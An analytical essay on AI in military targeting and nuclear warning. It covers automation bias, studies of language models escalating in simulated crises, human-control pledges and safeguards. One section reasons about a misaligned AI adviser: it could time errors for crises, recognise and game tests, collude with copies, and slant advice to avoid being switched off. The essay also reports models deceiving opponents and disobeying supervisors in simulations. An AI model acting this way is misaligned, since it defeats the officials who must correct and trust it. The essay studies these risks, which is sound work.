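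Since the strike, Palantir has built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These tools may catch the next outdated record, but staff could fall back into the same habit if they assume the new check finds everything.

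The Army has also reviewed an Iranian drone attack from the same war that killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March. A loudspeaker had announced "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier. Radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). If whoever gave the all-clear relied on an empty radar screen, this was an error of omission. But soldiers also said that commanders had ignored warnings about the port's poor defences, which is a separate problem from trusting a machine.

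### How carefully did people check Lavender?

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped to identify suspected militants in Gaza, conflict on how thoroughly people checked its output. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) repeats the claim that checks took 20 seconds, but Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think such accounts were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept before a strike.

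Both accounts could be partly true, for example if practice varied between units or over time. They imply different individual failures, but in either case senior officers made the important choice by setting the pace or the threshold.

What a check covers also matters more than how long it takes, because a check is only useful if it tests something the software could have got wrong. The National quotes a claim that Lavender was wrong in 10% of cases. If so, a list of 1,000 people would contain about 100 mistakes. A reviewer who only confirmed that each person was male, as one anonymous source described, would catch hardly any of them, because most of the people listed by mistake were presumably men too.

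### From air strikes to nuclear warning

These habits grew out of repetition, and nuclear war involves very little of it. Targeting staff may approve hundreds of strikes, and each one that seems to go well makes the next easier to approve. No officer has ever approved a nuclear launch on a computer's warning, so nobody can have got used to doing it. Missile-warning crews should also be more sceptical than a Patriot crew with a record of success, because they are used to false alarms. Drills, however, might encourage people to defer to the computer by teaching them to complete a checklist quickly.

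Nuclear warning also has heavier checks, but Minab is a reason not to judge its safety by the number of checks alone. Everyone who reviewed that target could have been careful and still approved it if they all relied on the same outdated record. Extra reviewers help much more when they have separate information, as the officers did in 1979 and 1980.

The comparison is closest for intelligence about whether an adversary is preparing to attack. That work is more like targeting than like missile detection, because analysts sort through large amounts of ambiguous material, software can take over much of the sorting, and a mistake may stay in a database for years. RYaN shows that this kind of work can go wrong without AI. An error would not launch a weapon by itself, but it could make leaders more likely to believe a false alarm from the sensors.

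Conventional targeting could also create a nuclear danger directly. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with after Minab, but in a war between nuclear powers, an outdated record might list an early-warning radar as an ordinary air-defence site. If one side struck the radar, the other could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

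## Whether more capable AI reduces the danger

Software that compared the outdated target record for the school in Minab with later satellite images would probably have caught the error. Much of the harm from machine advice comes from simple mistakes like this one, and better machines should make fewer of them. But safety also depends on how people treat a machine that is nearly always right.

### What a better machine could catch

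More capable software could also help with early warning. In June 1980, the false missile counts contradicted the satellite and radar readings on the same boards. A simple program could have compared them, but someone would have had to think of writing it. A general-purpose model might detect a contradiction it had not been programmed to look for, such as 220 missiles that had supposedly landed without any sign of an explosion. In 1983, it might have predicted that the sun, a Soviet satellite and an American missile field were about to line up.

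Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that better detection could prevent close calls like those of the Cold War because people would have fewer false alarms to act on, even if most of the remaining alarms were still false. Higgins also wants officers to be able to check the AI against independent sources, and suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. The warning system should still work if the AI fails. These precautions would remain necessary with a much better model, because it still could not learn from a real nuclear attack.

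Some advocates hope that AI would also make up for human panic and bias. Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, writing in Clingendael Spectator, complain that critics of AI take human judgement for granted. People differ in how much risk they accept, and some take more when they expect to lose. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists freedom from human bias and emotion among the attractions of language models. But emotion can also restrain people. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban Missile Crisis. That fear made both men look for a way out, and an AI adviser that cannot panic may also lack it.

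New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* proposes judging such tools against the present human process rather than perfection. This seems the right comparison. A president's decision after a 30-second briefing from an officer he barely knows is not a high standard to beat. But nobody has measured how often decisions would go wrong with or without such tools, so the comparison relies mostly on guesses.

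Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants to use AI to predict how an adversary would react. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), first published by RealClearDefense, he imagines American planners considering a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan. A model might give a 68% chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance that it would do nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input, and people would still decide. Peters considers it irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts reactions better than people do.

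It is hard to test whether a more capable model estimates the risk of nuclear escalation accurately. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that a US attack would provoke a nuclear strike on Guam, and that this is correct. The United States would have to carry out 29 such attacks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one nuclear strike. Researchers could test the model on smaller crises, and good results would be some reason to trust it, but they would not show whether the 10% should have been 2% or 30%. A planner might still find the number more convincing than an analyst who admits that nobody knows.

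### When a more accurate adviser does more harm

Suppose a system is wrong once in every 100 recommendations, and people follow half of its wrong ones. Over 1,000 recommendations, it makes ten mistakes and causes five bad decisions. A better system that is wrong only once in 1,000 recommendations would cause one bad decision over the same number, even if people stopped checking it and followed every recommendation.

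The calculation is

bad decisions = pieces of advice × error rate × share of wrong advice that people follow

so the ranking reverses if any of these is different enough. The better system causes more bad decisions if its true error rate is above 1 in 200, or if commanders consult it more than five times as often as the old one. The second is quite plausible, since people tend to find new uses for a tool that works well.

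The ranking also reverses if people were already good at catching the old system's mistakes. The table shows how much more accurate a new system must be, if people follow it every time, to match the old system with people checking it.

| Share of the old system's wrong advice that people followed | Reduction in errors needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 times |
| 1 in 10 | 10 times |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times |
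| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |

This is a problem for nuclear warning, because its officers have been very good at catching mistakes. They dismissed all the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If one such alarm in 1,000 would have led to a launch, a machine whose warnings everybody believed would have to raise one-thousandth as many false alarms to be as safe as the old equipment. A country gains more from a better machine when its present human checks are poor.

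People are unlikely to go from careful checking to complete obedience, though. Lyell and Coiera's review found more over-reliance on consistently accurate systems but did not find that people stop thinking altogether. If reliance rose about three and a half times, as the launch rate did in Tao's experiment when the AI had never failed, and errors fell tenfold, the better machine would cause only about a third as many bad decisions. For most everyday advice, more accurate machines should therefore reduce bad decisions overall, even if people rely on them more.

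A system that makes fewer mistakes overall can still be more dangerous if its mistakes tend to come in crises. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 pieces of advice come during crises, when a mistake could start a war. The old system's mistakes are spread evenly, so it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in those ten cases, and people follow half of those, or 0.05. The better system makes only one mistake, which people follow. If that mistake always comes in a crisis, the better system causes a fifth as many bad decisions overall but 20 times as many in crises. It is more dangerous than the old system whenever more than one in 20 of its mistakes comes in a crisis.

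There are good reasons to expect a model's errors to cluster somewhat in crises. A model learns mostly from peacetime data, while a crisis produces unfamiliar readings and gives an adversary the most to gain from deceiving it. By then, the people who rely on the model would also have gone longest without seeing it fail. Its accuracy in ordinary conditions may therefore be a very poor guide to its accuracy in a crisis.

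### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Advice on how to respond to a crisis often can't be marked right or wrong the way missile detection can. Researchers have therefore put language models into simulated crises and counted how often the models chose force.

The early studies are now mainly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, which suggests that training can matter as much as ability. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that offered no nuclear options, and found that the models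 could be more aggressive.

In February 2026, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes made a model's move more extreme to simulate accidents.

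The 95% figure has caused some confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and also for games with nuclear use. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. But the figure is a share of games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions, so the rate per decision could be much lower. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, about 96% of games would include nuclear use at least once.

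That helps explain why a larger study found much lower rates. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models single questions instead of having them play games. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats of nuclear force were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Even a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to it in almost half of games as long as Payne's, so the two results conflict less than they seem.

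Payne's game also had different rules. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so using a nuclear weapon was often a good way to win. The models also played leaders whose profiles included traits like a high tolerance for risk.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) made the incentive to launch even plainer. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, the instructions mentioned no civilians, and the country's leaders expected to win. Five models recommended a launch in most runs under every condition, while the other four varied. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

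Touchent then told the same model, in an English prompt, which language to reason in. In the same strategic position, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs that the prompt didn't, though this doesn't prove that those words made it launch less often.

### What the games show about advice

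Launch rates from games that reward launching poorly predict what a model would recommend to a real president. Inconsistent answers to the same question are more informative. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some trials and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who asked only once would not see that the answer could change.

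A staff officer could make some use of a model's inconsistency by asking it the same question 20 times. Wide disagreement among the answers would be a useful warning that the model has no firm basis for its advice, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the advice is good. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. A more capable model might become more consistent by making the same mistake every time.

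GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in Payne's games when it faced a deadline. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline, and in all eight with one. The deadline games also had different plots, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model could pass many tests with no time limit and then give much more aggressive advice when a president has ten minutes left to decide.

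It is unclear whether more capable AI reduces the danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour in simulations. Touchent's results for Anthropic's models show no simple trend either. When neither side was ahead, the small model Haiku launched in 33% of English runs, the mid-sized Sonnet in 93% and the large Opus in none. When the country was losing, Haiku launched in 10% and Opus in 90%. All of these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which might behave quite differently.

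In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a plausible explanation for the escalation. Published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, because governments want their adversaries to believe them. Private doubts about using nuclear weapons are much less likely to reach the training data, and experts have written relatively little about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. If so, a more capable model trained on the same texts could reproduce the same imbalance more skilfully. But in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own game between two AI-led nuclear powers, consider the cause unknown.

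Panda and Reddie also object to treating such games as evidence about human crises, because war games exist to study human judgement and a game without people is mainly a study of the software. They think AI is better used to write scenarios, suggest an adversary's possible moves to human players and analyse the players' discussions afterwards. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* defends a more ambitious use, having a model play through the same crisis hundreds of times to explore possible routes to escalation rather than to predict the outcome. That seems reasonable as long as nobody later cites the share of runs that ended in nuclear war as the probability of a real one.

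None of these studies tested how a person decides after seeing the model's advice. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders have too much confidence in their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives. This is probably right about a president asking a chatbot whether to launch, but it is less reassuring about the officers and analysts who prepare his briefing. He could reject AI advice on principle and still rely on a summary that AI helped to write. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already shape what human strategists discuss. The nuclear expert Tong Zhao, quoted in Tangermann's *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes*, says it is uncertain how far they do so in real military decisions.

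### An adviser with aims of its own

A capable AI might have aims that its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and might give bad advice because it serves those aims. Such advice would differ in three ways from the errors of a faulty chip, which are not meant to persuade anyone.

A system that understood its situation could choose when to make errors. Ordinary mistakes fall partly at random, and most do little harm, but such a system could give excellent advice for years and mislead people only when a great deal depended on its advice. Officers could then learn almost nothing about the danger from its average error rate, even if that rate were one in a million. In the earlier calculation, the system would deliberately make its one mistake during the crisis.

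A more capable AI could also hide its faults. If an ordinary program passes 10,000 realistic tests without an error, engineers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than three times in 10,000 under the same conditions. That reasoning no longer holds if the system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, a possibility that worries Carlsmith. Using several models would also be a weaker safeguard. Models trained on different data may make different accidental mistakes, but two copies with the same hidden aim could support each other's false reports.

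Finally, a more capable system could argue for its mistaken warnings. The false missile counts of 1980 made no sense, which helped people reject them. A persuasive system could explain away the missing radar echoes, anticipate an officer's objections and give each adviser the reason they were most likely to accept.

Payne's games give a small hint of what this might look like. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once the conflict reached the middle of the escalation scale, its actions were more aggressive than announced 70% of the time. Opponents failed to adjust even though the pattern was in their record of the game. But the game allowed bluffing, and the model was deceiving its opponent on behalf of its own side, so the result shows some skill at deception but very little about whether the model would deceive the people it advises.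 The simulations by Xu and colleagues are more relevant to that concern, because some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

A nuclear war would not necessarily serve a misaligned AI's goals, because it could destroy the power supply and computers the AI would need and kill the people who maintain them. The AI might have more reason to slant its assessments so that officials gave it wider access or did not switch it off. A crisis could still follow if it misjudged how far it could push them. Nuclear forces may also be a poor place for it to start seeking power, since they are among the most closely guarded systems in the world and it could start elsewhere.

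Nobody can yet inspect a model and prove that it has no such aims. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Methods for working out what happens inside a model are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. Officials would have to rely mainly on how the model behaves in tests, and a deceptive system could fake that behavior.

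### Where ability stops mattering

More capable AI should make fewer ordinary errors. It will probably get better at telling a missile from a reflection, finding outdated records and detecting conflicts between sources. But people will probably be more likely to follow the errors that remain, because they will have good reasons to trust the system and less practice at checking it. Greater capability also makes it possible for an AI adviser to deceive them deliberately. If the system is aligned and has a modest role, the reduction in errors may well be the largest of these effects. But better test results could also persuade officials to give a role to a misaligned system.

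Other parts of the danger don't depend on how capable the AI is. Better software can't recall a ballistic missile, give a president more time than the missile's flight allows, or supply examples of real nuclear attacks. Some of the most important parts of an adversary's plans may not be in any data because its leaders haven't decided on them yet.

Governments can also limit how a machine's output is used. They might let it count as evidence against an alarm, for example when the system finds nothing on radar, but never as confirmation of an attack. If the system wrongly dismissed a real attack, the country could lose its silo missiles but would still have its submarines. If it wrongly supported a false alarm, officers could not officially treat that as confirmation, though it might sway them anyway. An intruder or a misaligned system could still suppress a true warning. But the country could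 use much of what a capable machine is good at without making a nuclear launch depend on the machine being right.

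## What a human in the loop does and does not guarantee

Governments have mostly promised that a person will make the final decision, and have promised very little about how officers may use a machine's output. A human decision would be enough if the person reliably noticed when the machine was wrong, because they could then correct the error in time and the fourth premise would fail. The record is mixed. People caught every false alarm of 1979 and 1980, but also reportedly approved the strike on the school in Minab.

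### The pledges and the law

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing" and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. They did so in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The United States adopted very similar wording as national policy that October.

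On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the 2022 promise. If software warned a president of an attack and no analyst had checked the warning, that would break the 2022 promise but not the 2024 one. The 2022 wording is vague too, since "involvement" could describe an analyst who studies the radar data or one who only forwards the result. The Arms Control Association notes that there are no agreed definitions, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

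In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on military AI in general, which other countries may join voluntarily. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* describes its first version as 12 proposals, including a responsible human chain of command and the ability to disengage a system that misbehaves. Disengaging a warning program would do little good after a president had believed a false alarm. A 2025 draft from the international talks on autonomous weapons mentions automation bias, so its drafters evidently saw that putting a person in the loop is not enough. But the draft covers weapons that select and attack targets, so it does not apply to warning computers.

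On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that India and Pakistan abstained. Israel and North Korea voted against it, and the table shows how the other five voted.

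| Country | Public pledge of human control | Vote in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper of 2022, statement with China in 2024 | Against |
| United Kingdom | Joint paper of 2022 | Against |
| France | Joint paper of 2022 | Against |
| China | Statement with the United States in 2024 | Abstained |
| Russia | No comparable pledge known | Against |

Three of the governments that voted against had already promised not to let machines launch missiles, so these votes don't show that the governments want machines to do so. The United States may object mainly to the forum. When it opposed a separate resolution on military AI, its delegation complained of "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia's position is less clear. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited it to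 make the pledge, as TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* reported, and it does not seem to have done so.

The United Nations resolution also mentions automation bias, but in a passage about biases "impacting training data and algorithmic design", which could make the software's output wrong. That is an odd place for it, because automation bias is mainly a problem in the people who believe the output.

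American law deals more with carrying out a nuclear order than with what leads to it. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions. A launch officer turning a key would be such an action, but the officer would turn it even if the president had acted on a false warning. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure, while urging care.

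A Senate committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 would go further and ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It does not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Congress had not passed the act by 17 November 2026, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that Pentagon policy already forbids removing people from decisions on nuclear use, so the ban might not change much.

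### Before anyone decides to launch

A president could keep sole control over the launch order while software detected the missiles, assessed the adversary's intent and drew up the options. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) makes this its main criticism of the debate about humans in the loop. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it, expects AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support to affect how leaders interpret warnings. She thinks it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or need AI to keep up.

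At a congressional hearing that month, witnesses made a similar point about conventional strikes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

Efforts to stop missiles before they take off fall even further outside the pledges. American planners call these efforts "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a timeline. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the phrase to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy. The phrase now covers cyberattacks, sabotage and pre-emptive strikes on launchers. If software wrongly predicted a launch and the United States bombed the launcher with conventional weapons, the other country might respond with a nuclear weapon. The 2022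 and 2024 promises would arguably still be intact, because nobody on the American side would have decided to use one.

The New Republic focuses on Rhombus, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. Its software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78%, were accurate. That figure means little without knowing what the software predicted and whether the 7,000 errors were trivial or alarming. A program that predicted each day that no country would launch a nuclear attack would have been right all year, but its predictions wouldn't have helped anyone make decisions.

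Rhombus's officials, however, say the company helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that looked like nuclear preparations but wasn't. If so, the same kind of software can prevent a pre-emptive strike. The magazine's evidence that such software will be used to prompt one is mostly inference from contracts and commanders' statements.

Better tracking of an adversary's missiles can be dangerous even when it is accurate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers widespread use of AI to monitor other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising. A government that thinks a rival can find all of the government's missiles has more reason to fire them early, which leaves it less time to check its own warnings.

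### How much AI is in nuclear command now?

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command networks from intruders, but the department is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work.

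The head of US Strategic Command gave a different impression in March 2026, when he called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse and interpret large streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes him in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). These statements may not conflict, because a command can use AI every day to sort intelligence without connecting it to missile warning. The commander also has a reason to make his use of AI sound important, since his department has told everyone to become "AI-first".

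Scharre and Depp are probably right about the Pentagon's priorities, which is somewhat reassuring about the near future. It is less reassuring about intelligence, because they say the effort is going into planning and intelligence analysis, and nuclear decisions depend on both. The Pentagon also plans to integrate its conventional and nuclear command systems. In the Arms Control Association remarks, Kimball worries that an adversary's cyberattack on the conventional side could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. Integration could also bring a tool built for conventional war into nuclear planning without anyone treating this as a nuclear decision.

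Not every nuclear use of AI matters here. One benefit listed in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when equipment will need repair. A mistake there could be expensive, but it wouldn't cause a false warning of a missile attack.

### Perimeter

No country is known to have gone further in automating retaliation than the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a few former Soviet officers and engineers, so the details are uncertain.

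By their accounts, the leadership had to switch the system on during a crisis. It then monitored sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers reportedly considered and rejected a version without a crew. Russia is thought to have kept the system, but how much of it is automatic today is not public.

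As described, Perimeter had humans in the loop at two points, and a government operating it could probably say truthfully that people controlled the decision. But the crew would have had very little to check the machine against. The officers of June 1980 could telephone NORAD, whereas Perimeter's crew would have received authority only when they could no longer reach the General Staff. They could have refused to launch, but only by deciding alone, believing that their country had just been destroyed.

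Perimeter may also have made a false alarm less dangerous, because it waited for explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a hot spot on a satellite image. A leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died, though nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have waited. ChinaTalk's introduction to its interview with two former American officials presents such automation as something Russia needs and the United States doesn't, presumably because Russian leaders have more reason to fear losing control of their forces in a first strike.

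### Six safeguards

**Training that includes machine failures** makes people less likely to act on a wrong output. The most direct evidence is Tao's experiment, in which people who had seen the AI fail once were much less likely to follow its bad advice to strike first. But they received that advice only minutes after the failure, and nobody has tested whether the effect would last through years of uneventful shifts. Training with false data also carries risks. In November 1979, a simulated attack used for testing appeared on NORAD's live screens.

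Software might also remind people of their own biases. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where groups played through the same nuclear crisis three times. The second round added deepfakes, cyber disruption and AI-generated misinformation. The third kept these and added automatic warnings at points where bias might enter. Participants tended to trust the AI when it agreed with them and dismiss it when it didn't, which is nearly the opposite of what a check on their judgement requires. The workshop can't show whether the warnings helped, because every group played the rounds in the same order and had already practised the crisis twice by the third.

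**Access to raw sensor data** gives people a chance to correct an error before it spreads. It has the best historical evidence of the six, because officers used it to reject the false missile counts of 1979 and 1980. But the crew of the *Vincennes* had accurate altitude readings and didn't use them, so access helps only if someone is responsible for checking the data and knows how to read it. A model that fuses several sensors could leave fewer people with that skill.

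The Senate committee's draft would require adequate monitoring data for controllers of the systems it covers, and records of how the software selected targets. Records are useful for finding out later what went wrong, but they would help much less during the ten minutes before a launch.

Independent systems can reduce the number of convincing errors and expose the rest. On 6 June 1980, the software meant to catch NORAD's faulty messages failed, but separate sensor data still showed no attack. To be independent, a second system needs its own sensors, computers and, if it uses AI, training data. Officers also need a rule for when the systems disagree. Without one, they may believe whichever system confirms what they already think, as the workshop participants did.

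**Separating those who assess from those who respond** is meant to stop a doubtful warning from leading directly to action. Hardly anyone had formally studied this separation when Hart and Goldwater reported. It failed in June 1980 because Strategic Air Command's rule let it start the bombers' engines based on what its own screen showed. The command fixed that rule, but AI could undo the separation again, for example if one program both judged whether an attack was real and recommended the response. Any mistake in the judgment would then carry over into the recommendation.

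The person who doubts the machine must also be able to say so safely. To make this possible, Amoroso and colleagues want commanders to divide responsibility clearly in advance, ideally under a treaty and otherwise in national doctrine and manuals. The proposal is sensible, but they don't test it.

**Fail-safe reviews** are meant to remove errors before anyone has to catch them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which promotes them, defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well nuclear systems are protected from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. There is little public evidence about how many accidents they prevent. A different fault occurred within seven months of the one in November 1979, even if Harold Brown was right that the first could not recur. Williams warns that reviews of AI can't assume that a system behaves as its designers intended or that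 testers can fully validate it.

Reviews need data, and NORAD kept no records of false data until June 1980. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures and near misses, which could help. But a legal duty doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the work. Military Times reports that federal law requires the Pentagon to run a centre for protecting civilians. In May 2026, however, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the wider programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior committee had stopped meeting. The Pentagon's operational test office, which would check AI systems under the Senate draft, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

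Longer decision time gives every other check a better chance to work. The debate about it is mostly over launch on warning. No experiment has measured how many errors people would catch with ten more minutes, but the 1983 alarm suggests why the extra time matters. Soviet officers could infer almost nothing from an empty radar screen at first, but ten minutes later it would have been strong evidence that the satellite warning was wrong. Extra time helps much less if no new information will arrive.

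### Could the safeguards hide a real attack?

Anything that makes it harder to believe a false warning can also make it harder to believe a true one. To calculate this effect in a simple case, suppose two independent systems each detect 95% of real attacks and each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

| What counts as confirmation | Real attacks missed | False confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 5% | 1 day in 1,000 |
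| Both systems agree | 9.75% | 1 day in 1,000,000 |
| Either system | 0.25% | about 1 day in 500 |

Requiring two systems to agree nearly doubles the share of attacks missed. But if the chance of an attack is one in a million a day, as in the earlier illustration, a million days would include about one real attack. Over that period, using two systems instead of one would raise the chance of missing that attack by about 5 percentage points and remove about 999 false confirmations.

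The calculation leaves out the adversary. An attacker who knew that both systems had to agree could prevent a warning by blinding only one, and might therefore be more willing to attack. Officers could treat the sudden loss of a sensor as suspicious, but that would bring back some of the false alarms, since sensors also fail on their own.

The consequences of missing an attack depend on the country. The United States could still retaliate from its submarines, but a country that kept its whole arsenal at a few known sites might lose all of it. Such a country would find these safeguards much harder to accept, and its rivals have good reason to care how it weighs the risk of a missed attack against that of a false alarm.

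### Can anyone check a pledge?

Outsiders can count missile silos from space, but they can't see whether an officer at a console is thinking or just approving the machine's recommendation. To prove that its warning software is only advisory, a government would have to show rivals some of its most secret systems, and it could change the code as soon as the inspectors left. Arms control is weak even where compliance can be checked, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in 2026.

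The pledges still have some value. Leaders rarely want to give up control over nuclear weapons, so a promise to keep the launch decision in human hands is quite believable without inspection, but for the same reason it probably changes little. A promise to keep AI-generated predictions out of decisions about pre-emptive strikes, or to wait for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, would matter more. It would also slow a government's decisions somewhat, and its rivals would have more reason to suspect it of cheating.

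Talks could still help governments understand one another's procedures. Messmer suggests that all nuclear-armed states discuss how they see AI's role in their nuclear systems, beginning with unilateral statements if they can't agree on a joint one. The prospects are currently poor. The United States does not consider the UN the right place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reported that the 75 states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over those weapons in early December, at a conference the nuclear powers did not attend.

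Most of the six safeguards don't require an agreement, though. A country that checks its own warnings more carefully is less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not its rivals do the same or believe that it does. Strategic Air Command changed its rule about the bombers in 1980 without negotiating with anyone.
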